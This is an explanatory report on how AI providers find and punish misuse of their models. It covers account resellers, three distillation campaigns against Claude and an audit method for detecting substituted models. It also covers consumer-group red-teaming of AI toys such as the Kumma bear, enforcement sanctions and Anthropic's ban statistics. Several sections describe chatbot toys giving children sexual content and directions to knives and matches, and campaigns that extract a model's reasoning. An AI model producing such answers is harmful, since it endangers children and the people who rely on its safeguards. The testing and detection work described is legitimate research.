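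The rule will mainly affect services that want to operate openly. People who sell access from fraudulent accounts were already breaking the provider's terms and won't apply for approval, so the provider still has to find their accounts.

### The market for cheap accounts

Okta found more than half a dozen advertisements for discounted AI access on underground forums and messaging services, and considers them a small fraction of the market. They usually offered 70% to 90% off subscription prices. One seller of Claude access said on its website that it charged 5% to 15% of the official price per token, and that it could do so because its pool of accounts held free promotional credits.

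That business was small. A configuration mistake by its operators revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. A similar service also had fewer than 1,000. Okta thinks the Chinese-language market is much larger, partly because people in China often can't buy American models directly. Many of the buyers may only want a coding assistant they can afford, but they share their accounts with anyone else who pays.

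Okta points out that an illicit customer can conceal their identity by using a reseller that doesn't forward their true IP address. Many resellers also accept cryptocurrency and ask for no personal information, so even they may know little about who is paying.

Stopping a reseller can require help from companies outside the AI industry. Even if Anthropic closed every account in the Claude reseller's pool, the reseller's website could still sell access through new ones. Okta reported the reseller to both Anthropic and Cloudflare, whose network delivered the website. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the site but, as of July 16, had declined to act against a related domain.

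Okta recommends requiring a passkey at sign-up to make new accounts harder to mass-produce. It has not yet seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, though this may partly be because few AI services require them. It also recommends replacing permanent API keys with access tokens that expire quickly. Okta sells products for both purposes, but short-lived tokens do limit the damage from theft, because a copied token soon expires while a copied key works until someone cancels it. Tokens would help less against a reseller that controls the account and can request new ones.

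Account theft may be easier to notice than fraudulent registration, because the victim has a reason to complain. A seller of accounts for an AI video service told Okta that a stolen account was more likely to be shut down than one created for the buyer. The seller had a history of cheating customers, so this may only have been a sales pitch.

### Three distillation campaigns

The most detailed public account of a provider uncovering such a network concerns rival AI companies. They wanted Claude's answers for *distillation* (training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one). AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they generally forbid competitors from doing so with answers bought through an API.

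OpenAI's November policy bans customers from using its models to write, score, rank or filter training data for a substitute model. The ban applies even if they do this work for someone else and never train a model themselves. This matters for intermediaries because a reseller that forwards its customers' requests can keep the answers and sell them as training material.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's capabilities through fraudulent accounts and resellers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of just under 700 per account, which is not much for an ordinary app.

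| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Signals that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
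| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

A single request would rarely have revealed anything. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which thousands of honest developers might write. The prompt looked suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Some prompts gave better clues. For example, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which is useful for teaching another model to reason.

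These networks made one customer look like many, which is the reverse of the detection problem a router creates. Adding up flags by account would have produced 24,000 small totals, so Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together before the totals were useful.

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says this gave it a rare view of a whole campaign, from data collection to product launch, but doesn't say when it cut off the accounts. A provider can learn who is behind a network by watching it, but the network keeps collecting answers in the meantime.

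Anthropic says it attributed all three campaigns with high confidence, in some cases with support from other companies that had seen the same actors. Shared payments and synchronised timing are good evidence that accounts belong together, but linking them to a named company depends mostly on metadata that Anthropic hasn't published, so outsiders can't check that link. The post includes no response from the three companies, which compete with Anthropic, and it uses the findings to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

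Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. If so, distillation makes harmful products harder to detect, because someone could build them on a model whose traffic Anthropic never sees. But Anthropic reports no tests of the three companies' models and doesn't measure how much the companies gained from Claude's answers, so the claim that illicit copying explains a significant part of their progress has much less support than the claim that the copying took place.

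Anthropic responded with classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems that look for distillation in API traffic, including attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning. It built tools to identify coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts and began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened verification for the types of account that fraudsters used most, and was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. That last measure may be the hardest, because the clear explanations that help customers are also useful for training rival models.

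According to Okta, Anthropic also developed a fingerprinting system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, then said it would remove the system because it had other detection methods. A provider would need other evidence before closing an account, because the time zone would apply equally to an honest start-up in Singapore. Anthropic has published no false-positive rate for any of these measures.

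Other providers have faced similar campaigns. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a September 30, 2026 report titled *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working together against distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Cooperation makes sense because a reseller that offers several companies' models leaves traces with each of them.

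The same tools could help find harmful products. A fake-review business might use the same payment card or system prompt across 50 accounts. But distillation is unusually easy to detect when a provider compares accounts, because it needs huge numbers of similar requests. A business generating only a few hundred reviews a day would be much harder to detect, and a provider may put less effort into finding it than into protecting its own technology.

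### What buyers of resold access receive

Developers who buy from an unofficial reseller can't be sure which model they are getting. The reseller can charge for an expensive model, supply a cheaper one and keep the difference. This mainly defrauds the buyer, but it also affects safety, because a developer may have chosen the expensive model for how it handles distressed or underage users.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, compared official APIs with unofficial ones on usefulness, safety and whether the model was the one advertised. Huxiu reports that the largest performance gap was 47.21% and that safety behaviour was significantly unpredictable. It also reports that models failed 45.83% of fingerprint tests, which check whether a model's answers have the characteristic patterns of the advertised model.

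Huxiu attributes the weaker performance mainly to resellers limiting computing time per request and to extra steps that filter or rewrite answers. These could make a genuine model perform badly. The failed identity tests point more towards substitution, although heavy rewriting might also cause a genuine model to fail them.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that tries to distinguish substitution from harmless differences of this kind. It uses questions at the edge of what a model knows, which the model answers consistently but other models often answer differently. These fall between common questions, which nearly every model can answer, and very obscure ones, where a model's answers change from one attempt to the next. The consistent answer doesn't have to be right. For instance, if the official model always gives the same wrong year for the opening of a minor bridge,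 that mistake helps identify it.

The auditor first has the official model propose such questions, all with numerical answers, and keeps those it answers the same way under different settings. Next, the auditor asks them again to measure how often the official model departs from its own stored answers. From this the method calculates an upper limit for the true rate, *p*₀, with 99% confidence. Finally, the auditor puts the questions to the reseller. If *n* answers are usable and *k* of them differ from the stored ones, the method calculates the probability of at least *k* differences when each has probability *p*₀:

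*P*(*X* ≥ *k*), where *X* ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*₀)

If this probability is below 5%, the audit reports a different model.

Suppose the official model's answers differ from its stored answers on 7 of 100 questions. The upper limit *p*₀ is then about 15%, and a reseller who also answers 100 questions fails only if 22 or more answers differ, a wide margin that protects honest resellers. In a comparison of four models, the official model matched its stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models matched them only 44% to 79%. Most substitutes would therefore be easy to spot, though a close match might require more questions.

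To check the method, Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models against one another. The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price range. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of a model against itself, or in 30 separate tests with varied settings. If the 46 tests are treated as independent, these results are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6%.

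They then audited 28 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular reseller, on six platforms. Seven were inconsistent with the official model, and most of these were supposed to be expensive proprietary models. At a false-alarm rate of 6%, 28 endpoints serving the official models would produce fewer than two false alarms on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven. But six platforms are too few to estimate how common substitution is across the market, and the test can't show whether a reseller meant to deceive anyone.

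A reseller could also use the cheap model for only some requests. In simulations, a two-round version of the test detected this 95% of the time when as few as 15% of requests went to the cheap model. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready, so a developer could repeat it every month.

A reseller can also read everything sent through its service. If the homework app used a reseller, the reseller could collect the students' questions, and Okta notes that some sellers earn extra income from such data. Others attack their customers directly. *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study summarised by Huxiu, examined 28 paid and 400 free services. It found nine that inserted malicious code, 17 that tried to steal cloud credentials the researchers had left as bait, and one that stole cryptocurrency. These were a small minority, but the developer of a tutoring app could not easily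 have told them from the rest.

Outside auditors can tell that a reseller's answers look wrong, but not which accounts the reseller uses. A provider could find out by buying access from the reseller, sending a distinctive request and searching its own logs for it. If the request appeared there, the provider would have identified one of the reseller's accounts. If it didn't, the reseller probably sent it to another company's model, and the provider would have no account to close.

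## Harmful products found by journalists, consumer groups and researchers

Journalists, consumer groups and researchers find harmful products by buying them, using them as a customer would, recording what they do and publishing the results. As buyers, they can observe things that never reach the provider, such as the recommended age on the box and the product's answers as a child hears them. They don't need the provider's cooperation, and they can provoke faults that ordinary customers would rarely encounter.

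### PIRG's test of four toys

The best-documented case is Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside. Its maker, FoloToy, is based in Singapore. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, surveys the toy market every year and first included AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). It bought Kumma and three other toys for the report. The others were Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12 that has no connection with xAI's model of the same name; Miko 3, a robot on wheels for ages 5 to 10; and Robot MINI, which couldn't hold an internet connection long enough for a full test.

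The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They raised the last three subjects early in some conversations and over sessions of ten minutes to an hour in others. The long sessions mattered because a chatbot's safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on, which OpenAI had acknowledged that August. The researchers set the age to five on toys that had an age setting, which Kumma did not.

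Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid questions about mature subjects or refer the user to an adult. Grok remained cautious in longer sessions too. It would talk about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but refused to give its imaginary warrior a weapon. Miko 3 retained almost nothing between prompts, so users could not gradually weaken its safeguards. Both still made mistakes by saying where to find plastic bags, and Miko 3 also suggested where to look for matches.

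Kumma did much worse. On its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, it told users where they might find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In one long session, a researcher moved the conversation from the cartoon Peppa Pig to suitable activities for a date, then mentioned "kink". Kumma explained the term, listed several varieties and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other sessions, it described sex positions and how to tie up a partner. Unprompted, it also brought up sexual role-play involving teachers and students, and parents and children.

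FoloToy let customers choose among several models on a web page. In one of the best-known findings, Kumma gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match while running Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. OpenAI would have missed that conversation even if it had read every request sent to GPT-4o.

The researchers were adults looking for problems, and they acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. The toys also gave different answers to the same question at different times. The test therefore shows what Kumma could say, but not how often children heard it. Common Sense Media (2026), another American group, found that 27% of the outputs it collected from three AI toys were not appropriate for children, though that figure also depends on the questions its testers chose.

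### Whether OpenAI had noticed

Before publication, PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on companies that use its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to keep minors safe, and said it monitors activity for violations. PIRG asked a general question, and the answer it reported did not mention FoloToy.

PIRG published its report on November 13, 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. In a statement to PIRG quoted by Futurism, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company had suspended the developer "for violating our policies". The following week, OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI said it monitors and enforces its rules for every developer on the API.

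OpenAI did not claim in any of these statements to have noticed the bear before PIRG did. The timing strongly suggests that PIRG's report prompted the suspension. It is possible that OpenAI's systems had flagged some of Kumma's conversations but nobody had yet acted on the flags.

Monitoring could also have worked as designed and still missed the bear's sexual conversations. If they made up only a tiny share of Kumma's traffic, a reviewer's random sample would probably have contained none. PIRG's researchers could prompt such conversations themselves instead of waiting for a child to do so.

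The system prompt might have made up for the small numbers. If FoloToy's prompt told the model it was a teddy bear talking to children, a single long conversation about sexual role-play would have been enough to justify a closer look, but if it described only a friendly companion, the same conversation could have passed for an adult's. The prompt isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which kind OpenAI received.

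### Kumma's return and the dispute over its model

FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then suspended sales of all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit. It was selling toys again less than two weeks after the report. In a LinkedIn statement of November 25, quoted in MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*, FoloToy said it had spent a full week on review and testing and had strengthened its content moderation and cloud-based safeguards. It added that it was the only one of the three companies PIRG named to suspend sales voluntarily. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that the bear still cost $99.

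Journalists found three different answers on FoloToy's own pages about which model the returning bear, Kumma, used. Futurism found GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Instant among the choices on Kumma's web portal and concluded that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Gizmodo concluded the same from a statement on FoloToy's website that the toys ran on GPT-4o. MustShareNews found a statement on the site that the bear used Coze, a chatbot service from the Chinese company ByteDance.

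For a further report in March 2026, PIRG asked OpenAI about FoloToy's access. FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI replied that the company's access remained revoked, according to Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. OpenAI's reply is the best available evidence about the suspension, because OpenAI knows which accounts it has closed. It contradicts the inference that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access, but it doesn't establish which model the bear used.

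PIRG thought FoloToy's claim might be false. Landymore adds that FoloToy could have opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. Those models don't include GPT-5.1, so they would not explain a menu that offered it. FoloToy might also have bought access through an intermediary. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it had revoked FoloToy's access while an OpenAI model was still answering children.

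OpenAI could probably have found this out by buying a bear and running the same log search that can expose a reseller's account, although an account with zero data retention would have left nothing to search. OpenAI has not said whether it tried, and according to Landymore it declined to clarify the matter.

The Kumma bear improved, whichever model it was running. When PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report, Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The suspension, the bad publicity or a better model may have contributed, and there is no way to separate their effects.

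### The voice-controlled rifle

OpenAI says it found one product, a voice-controlled rifle, without outside help. In January 2025, a video on Reddit showed a developer known as STS 3D speaking to the motorised rifle, which then aimed and fired at nearby walls. One command began "ChatGPT, we're under attack from the front left and front right". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the device used OpenAI's Realtime API, an interface for live spoken conversation, to interpret the commands.

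OpenAI cut the developer off. A spokesperson told Futurism that the company had "proactively identified" the violation and had told the developer to stop before the magazine contacted it. The spokesperson cited rules against using OpenAI's models to build or operate weapons, or to automate some systems that people's safety depends on.

"Proactively" could mean that OpenAI's monitoring picked out the traffic, or that an employee saw the public video. The traffic alone would have been ambiguous, since a player could give the same command in a shooting game. A mention of a real rifle in the developer's instructions to the model would have made it much clearer. The video removed all doubt because it showed the rifle itself, which isn't visible in API traffic.

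This case also differs from Kumma because STS 3D had built only one device, so there were no customers to protect and nothing to recall. OpenAI needed to stop only one person, whose publicity for the device had already provided the evidence.

### From a product to an account

When an outsider finds a harmful product, the provider must identify the API account behind it before acting. In December 2025, PIRG reported that a talking bunny from the company Alilo, marketed for children as young as three, had given sexually explicit answers. The bunny's advertising named GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. OpenAI told Ars Technica that it was investigating Alilo and whether the company was sending any traffic through OpenAI's API.

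This answer was reasonable, because a manufacturer can print a famous model's name on a box without using the model, and one that does use it may have bought access under another company's name. But it also means that OpenAI had no ready list of toymakers. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's reports, told Landymore that an AI company should at least keep a list of everyone who has said they want to make a product for children.

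For the March 2026 report, PIRG checked whether providers were collecting that information by signing up for developer access at five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and only Anthropic asked whether the planned product was for minors. PIRG's researchers then built a chatbot that imitated a children's teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's question alone did not stop the researchers.

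The mock bears are good evidence about sign-up but weak evidence about what providers do afterwards, because no child ever used them. A provider might well have caught a real toy once it had traffic to examine.

The same investigations found more than two dozen toys marketed as running on leading companies' models. At least five were advertised as using Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers from using the Gemini API in products for minors. Here too, the claims may be false, or Google may have agreed to different terms with some customers. Google has published a case study on Miko, from which Murray and colleagues inferred that Gemini helps filter what Miko's robots say.

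Outsiders have a few other ways to identify the provider. Kumma's web portal named its default model. For Curio's rocket, PIRG had to read the fine print, which listed OpenAI and Perplexity, another AI company, among the firms that might receive a child's data. The researchers still couldn't tell which model the rocket used.

In November 2026 the BBC tested a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a message for people in a self-harm crisis. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody could establish who made the toy. Without a maker's name, a provider would have to find the account by searching its logs for the toy's answers, and it would first need to know that the toy used its model.

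### When shops act first

A shop can remove a toy without finding out which model is inside. After PIRG's 2026 report, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys the group had flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*).

Two toys did especially badly. The GoLabs AI Panda gave the researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Alilo's bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, although the company had promised a detailed review after the 2025 test. PIRG concluded that any fixes Alilo had made were not enough. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that NBC News found in its own test that a plush cat from Contixo could easily be coaxed into graphic descriptions of historical atrocities.

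On November 23, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. Within two weeks, Amazon had removed products from eight makers, including Alilo, Contixo, Curio and Miko, according to the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Amazon also said that brands must now get its approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Fairplay's programme director complained that Amazon had missed a few toys and had not explained how approval would work. Tangermann noted that eBay had not taken similar action.

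A shop can also read what the developer tells customers. The organisations behind the letter found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, many of them promoted for children as young as three but with an age setting of 16 to 18. A developer might tell its provider that such a toy is for older teenagers. The listing contradicts that description, but the provider could not tell this from the API requests.

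Removing a product from a shop also has limits. FoloToy sold Kumma through its own website, which Amazon doesn't control. And a toy that a child already has keeps talking after the listing disappears. A model provider can stop it from talking by revoking access, at least until the maker switches to another model.

### What the known cases can show

Toys dominate the public record partly because they are easy to buy and their failures are newsworthy. Providers discover some other products themselves. In 2024, Microsoft found that a group was using stolen keys to reach OpenAI's image model on Azure. The group sold access to a tool it had built for this, which customers used to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft sued that December and made the case public the following month.

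| Product | Who found the harm | Time on sale beforehand | What the provider did | Whether it came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma bear | PIRG, November 2025 | Unknown | OpenAI suspended FoloToy | Yes, in under two weeks; model disputed |
| Voice-controlled rifle | OpenAI, by its own account, January 2025 | Never sold | OpenAI cut off the developer | No return reported |
| Alilo bunny | PIRG, December 2025 and November 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI investigated whether Alilo used its API; outcome unknown | It failed again a year later; Amazon then removed it |
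| Unidentified plush toy | BBC, November 2026 | Unknown | Nothing reported | Unknown |
| Tool for sexual images of celebrities | Microsoft, 2024 | Unknown | Microsoft blocked the access and sued | Unknown |

Without launch dates, it is hard to judge how long providers had to notice these products. If Kumma had been on sale for two weeks before PIRG bought it, OpenAI could fairly say it had little time to notice, but two years would reflect much worse on the company. Providers know when each account sent its first request, and they could publish the time between that request and the product's discovery without naming the customer.

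Kumma proves that a developer can sell a toy built on a leading provider's model, with poor safeguards, until a consumer group tests it. But these five cases can't show how often monitoring fails, because providers rarely announce the products they stop early. For example, OpenAI may have quietly closed a hundred toymakers' accounts in 2025, which would make Kumma an exception, or it may have closed none.

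A provider could estimate what share of harmful products it catches by checking outsiders' discoveries against its own files. Suppose outsiders found 20 harmful products on its API, and its staff had already identified 10 of them. That would suggest the provider catches about half of such products. If it had found 100 in total, there would be about 200, including those nobody had found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by catching and marking some and then counting the marked fish in a second catch.

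The estimate holds only if the products that outsiders find are as easy for the provider to detect as the ones they miss, which is probably not true. A reporter can buy a teddy bear, but a fake-review business may sell only to customers it trusts, and the people its reviews mislead don't learn who wrote them. The figure of one half would therefore apply at best to consumer products that anyone can buy.

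### Reporting a product to its provider

Providers accept complaints from the public. OpenAI has an online form for reporting content, and Anthropic's 2025 usage policy gave an email address for reporting harmful outputs and mentioned a report button in Anthropic's own products. These channels suit someone who has seen a bad answer in ChatGPT or Claude, but a parent whose child's toy has said something alarming has no report button and may not know which company to write to.

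A useful report would include the product's name, the exact words it used, and the date and time, so that the provider could look for the conversation in its logs. A link to the product would be even better. That isn't possible for a teddy bear, but the researchers who tracked OpenAI's store of custom GPTs could send a list of the offending GPTs, each with its own public page, and most of them were gone within two weeks.

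A journalist's request for comment often serves as a complaint. OpenAI made its statements on FoloToy, Alilo and the rifle in reply to the press or to PIRG. This gets a quick response when a product makes a good story, but it is little help to a parent with an ordinary complaint.

Some provider rules may also discourage people from looking for harmful products. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". This rule doesn't seem to cover PIRG's purchase of a toy, since someone who buys a bear in a shop has no contract with OpenAI. But the researchers built the mock teddy bears with developer accounts, so on a broad reading of the rule, OpenAI could have closed their account.

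The rule may exist because a tester and an attacker can send identical prompts, and an attacker who is caught can always claim to have been doing research. But in 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the fear of losing an account or being sued discourages honest safety research. They proposed that companies promise not to punish good-faith research in the public interest. A provider could limit the promise to people who register beforehand and report what they find, but then it wouldn't protect anyone who tested the provider without warning it.

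Testing can also cause trouble for the developer. If a researcher posing as a child asks a toy sexual questions for an hour, the provider receives them under the toymaker's API key, and its classifiers can't distinguish the researcher from a real child. The provider might then flag a small toymaker repeatedly even if its toy refused every question.

### Telling other providers

FoloToy could use models from more than one company, so a suspension by one took away only some of its options. Mistral's model had given the instructions for lighting a match, and OpenAI could not cut off FoloToy's access to it. If OpenAI had told Mistral what it knew, Mistral could have examined its own traffic from FoloToy.

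Providers already exchange some information of this kind. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. These arrangements focus on copying models and on severe dangers. The major providers have announced no similar arrangement to share information about developers who lose access over an unsafe consumer product.

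Such an exchange would make a ban harder to evade, but it would also spread mistakes. A developer wrongly suspended by one provider could lose access to every model at once, with no obvious place to appeal. The entries would also need updating. A list compiled in mid-December 2025 would have included FoloToy, whose bear was among the better-behaved toys in PIRG's tests a year later. It might not have included Alilo, because OpenAI was still checking whether the company was using its API.

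## Warnings, restrictions and loss of access

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published transcripts of conversations with the company's teddy bear. Providers rarely have evidence that strong. More often, they see that an account has too many flags but can't tell whether the developer, one end user or the classifier is at fault. Closing the account could then shut down a legitimate product, so OpenAI also has milder sanctions.

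### OpenAI's sequence

OpenAI describes most of these steps in its guide to the safety checks introduced with GPT-5. For the homework app, they would work as follows, from mildest to most severe.

| Sanction | What triggers it | Who loses service | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed answer | One student may have broken the rules | That student, briefly | The answer appears if further checks find no problem |
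| Blocked safety identifier | OpenAI is highly confident of a violation | That student | OpenAI cannot currently lift the block |
| Error and warning email | The app repeatedly sends high-risk requests | Students whose requests fail | The high-risk requests stop |
| Loss of one model | High-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days | Every student, unless the app can use another model | No published end date |
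| Loss of the account | The developer's organisation repeatedly breaks the rules | Every student, on all OpenAI models | No published end date |

OpenAI doesn't promise to go through the steps in order. FoloToy lost access less than seven days after PIRG published its report, so a seven-day deadline starting at publication would not have expired.

The one-week grace period suits careless developers much better than malicious ones. An honest developer can usually find the student responsible and add a filter in that time, provided that somebody reads the warning. OpenAI also lets developers have warnings and deactivation notices about a particular identifier sent straight to their own support or investigation staff. But a fake-review business that writes 300 reviews a day could publish another 2,100 before the deadline and use the time to open an account elsewhere.

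Developers assign the identifiers themselves, so blocking one works only if the developer cooperates. Otherwise, OpenAI's remaining option is to act against the whole organisation.

For OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models, the suspension itself seems to last about seven days. After OpenAI suspends a user or an organisation over suspicious activity, requests return an error labelled "cyber_policy". OpenAI tells customers who need access back "before the 7-day period ends" to contact support. A penetration-testing firm could therefore lose the model in the middle of a job and get it back after the client's deadline.

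OpenAI may also stop individual requests from organisations whose prompts it does not store. The error can arrive partway through an answer, so a developer's software has to handle partial replies as well as missing ones.

### How Anthropic's process differs

Anthropic warns API customers when the running total of violations across their whole account reaches certain thresholds. The homework app could therefore get a warning after ten students each broke a rule once, even if no single student had done enough to attract attention. Anthropic's public instructions on warnings and appeals don't give the thresholds or a fixed period between a warning and a ban.

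A developer who thinks Anthropic has issued a warning by mistake can email the company with details while the product is still running. This is probably the best time to settle a dispute, because nobody has lost service yet.

Anthropic gives three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, an account created from an unsupported location, and other breaches of the terms of service. To appeal, the customer logs in to claude.ai with the banned account and fills in a form. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold for "unusual activity" while leaving its members' own accounts in good standing. Members see the hold when they log in and can ask Anthropic's safeguards team for a review.

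Subscribers can usually export their data after a ban, although Anthropic may restrict what they get depending on the violation. The plans it lists for export are consumer plans. Exporting data matters less for the homework app, because its developer would normally keep students' conversations on its own server.

Anthropic warns that replies currently take longer than normal because of a recent launch and more email. The wait can do more harm to a developer, who may be losing customers every day, than to a subscriber who has lost a tool. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a decision by a particular date in its appeal instructions.

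### Four half-years of bans

On its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, 690,000 for the first half of 2025, 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
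|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals, and some appeals in one period may concern bans from the period before.

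The reversal rate covers only appealed bans, so it doesn't show what share of all bans were wrong. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 11 million accounts whose owners never appealed. If none of those bans was wrong, the 42,000 bans reversed on appeal would be the only mistakes, or about 0.4% of all bans. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The second figure is probably much too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But some innocent people don't appeal either, and reviewers can wrongly reject appeals.

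Anthropic could narrow this range by having staff check a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. If they checked 1,000 and found 20 mistakes, the best estimate would be about 220,000 wrongful bans among the 11 million, give or take 100,000.

The totals have a bigger flaw as a measure of action against harmful products. They combine API accounts with ordinary Claude accounts, so banning one person who asked for spam counts the same as banning a developer with 10,000 users. They also combine bans made for different reasons, so a fake-review business, a student in an unsupported country and a reseller's spare account each add one to the total. And they leave out milder sanctions, such as warnings, which might be how Anthropic deals with most careless developers.

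OpenAI, Google and Microsoft don't appear to publish a comparable series of figures on bans, appeals and reversals for their AI services, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic bans unusually many accounts or makes unusually many mistakes.

### What might explain the jump in 2026

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, but did not explain the increase in its report. None of the available explanations fits very well.

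Anthropic's two reports from 2025 list only usage policy violations as grounds for enforcement, while both reports from 2026 add breaches of its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on supported regions. Including bans on these grounds would raise the total if Anthropic had previously left them out. But the wider wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, so it can't explain the much larger rise that followed.

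Anthropic's campaign against Chinese companies and resellers could also explain some of the 11.4 million accounts, but probably only a small share. The three distillation networks it exposed in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts, or 0.2% of the total. Even a hundred times as many would be only about a fifth. The rule against companies with majority owners in unsupported regions probably explains even less, because it applies to companies, and Anthropic doesn't have millions of them as customers.

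Some of the increase may reflect more people using Claude. But bans rose much faster than Anthropic's reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation, which roughly tripled over the same two half-years, from 5,005 to 15,079. The comparison is rough because Anthropic changed how it described the count of reports and may have improved its detection.

Mass-produced accounts could explain almost any number of bans. One operation in Vietnam, which Microsoft calls Storm-1152, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a history of the company's actions against cybercrime. If similar sellers had targeted Claude, Anthropic could have banned millions of accounts without many more people being behind them.

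The appeal rate is evidence against fake accounts being the main explanation for the increase in bans. Someone who registers thousands of accounts has little reason to contest each ban, so the share of bans appealed should have fallen. It barely changed, from 3.6% to 3.5%. Sellers might have automated their appeals, or their customers might have appealed without knowing how the accounts were obtained, but a large part of the increase may well have come from bans on ordinary users.

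The tripling of the reversal rate supports the same conclusion. Anthropic may have introduced a detection method that made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Anthropic also began introducing identity checks in April 2026, which could have made mistakes easier to correct because adults wrongly taken for children could now prove their age. A backlog of older appeals can't be the main cause, because Anthropic received only 52,000 appeals in the previous half-year and would have had to reverse most of them.

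According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which describes the company's filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic expanded its systems for detecting and restricting violations in August and September 2026. That was too late to affect the latest half-year figure, but the next one may be higher still if the systems work as intended. Anthropic also estimates in the filing that accounts whose access it later limited or ended had provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. The people losing access therefore include customers who pay a good deal, as well as owners of free accounts.

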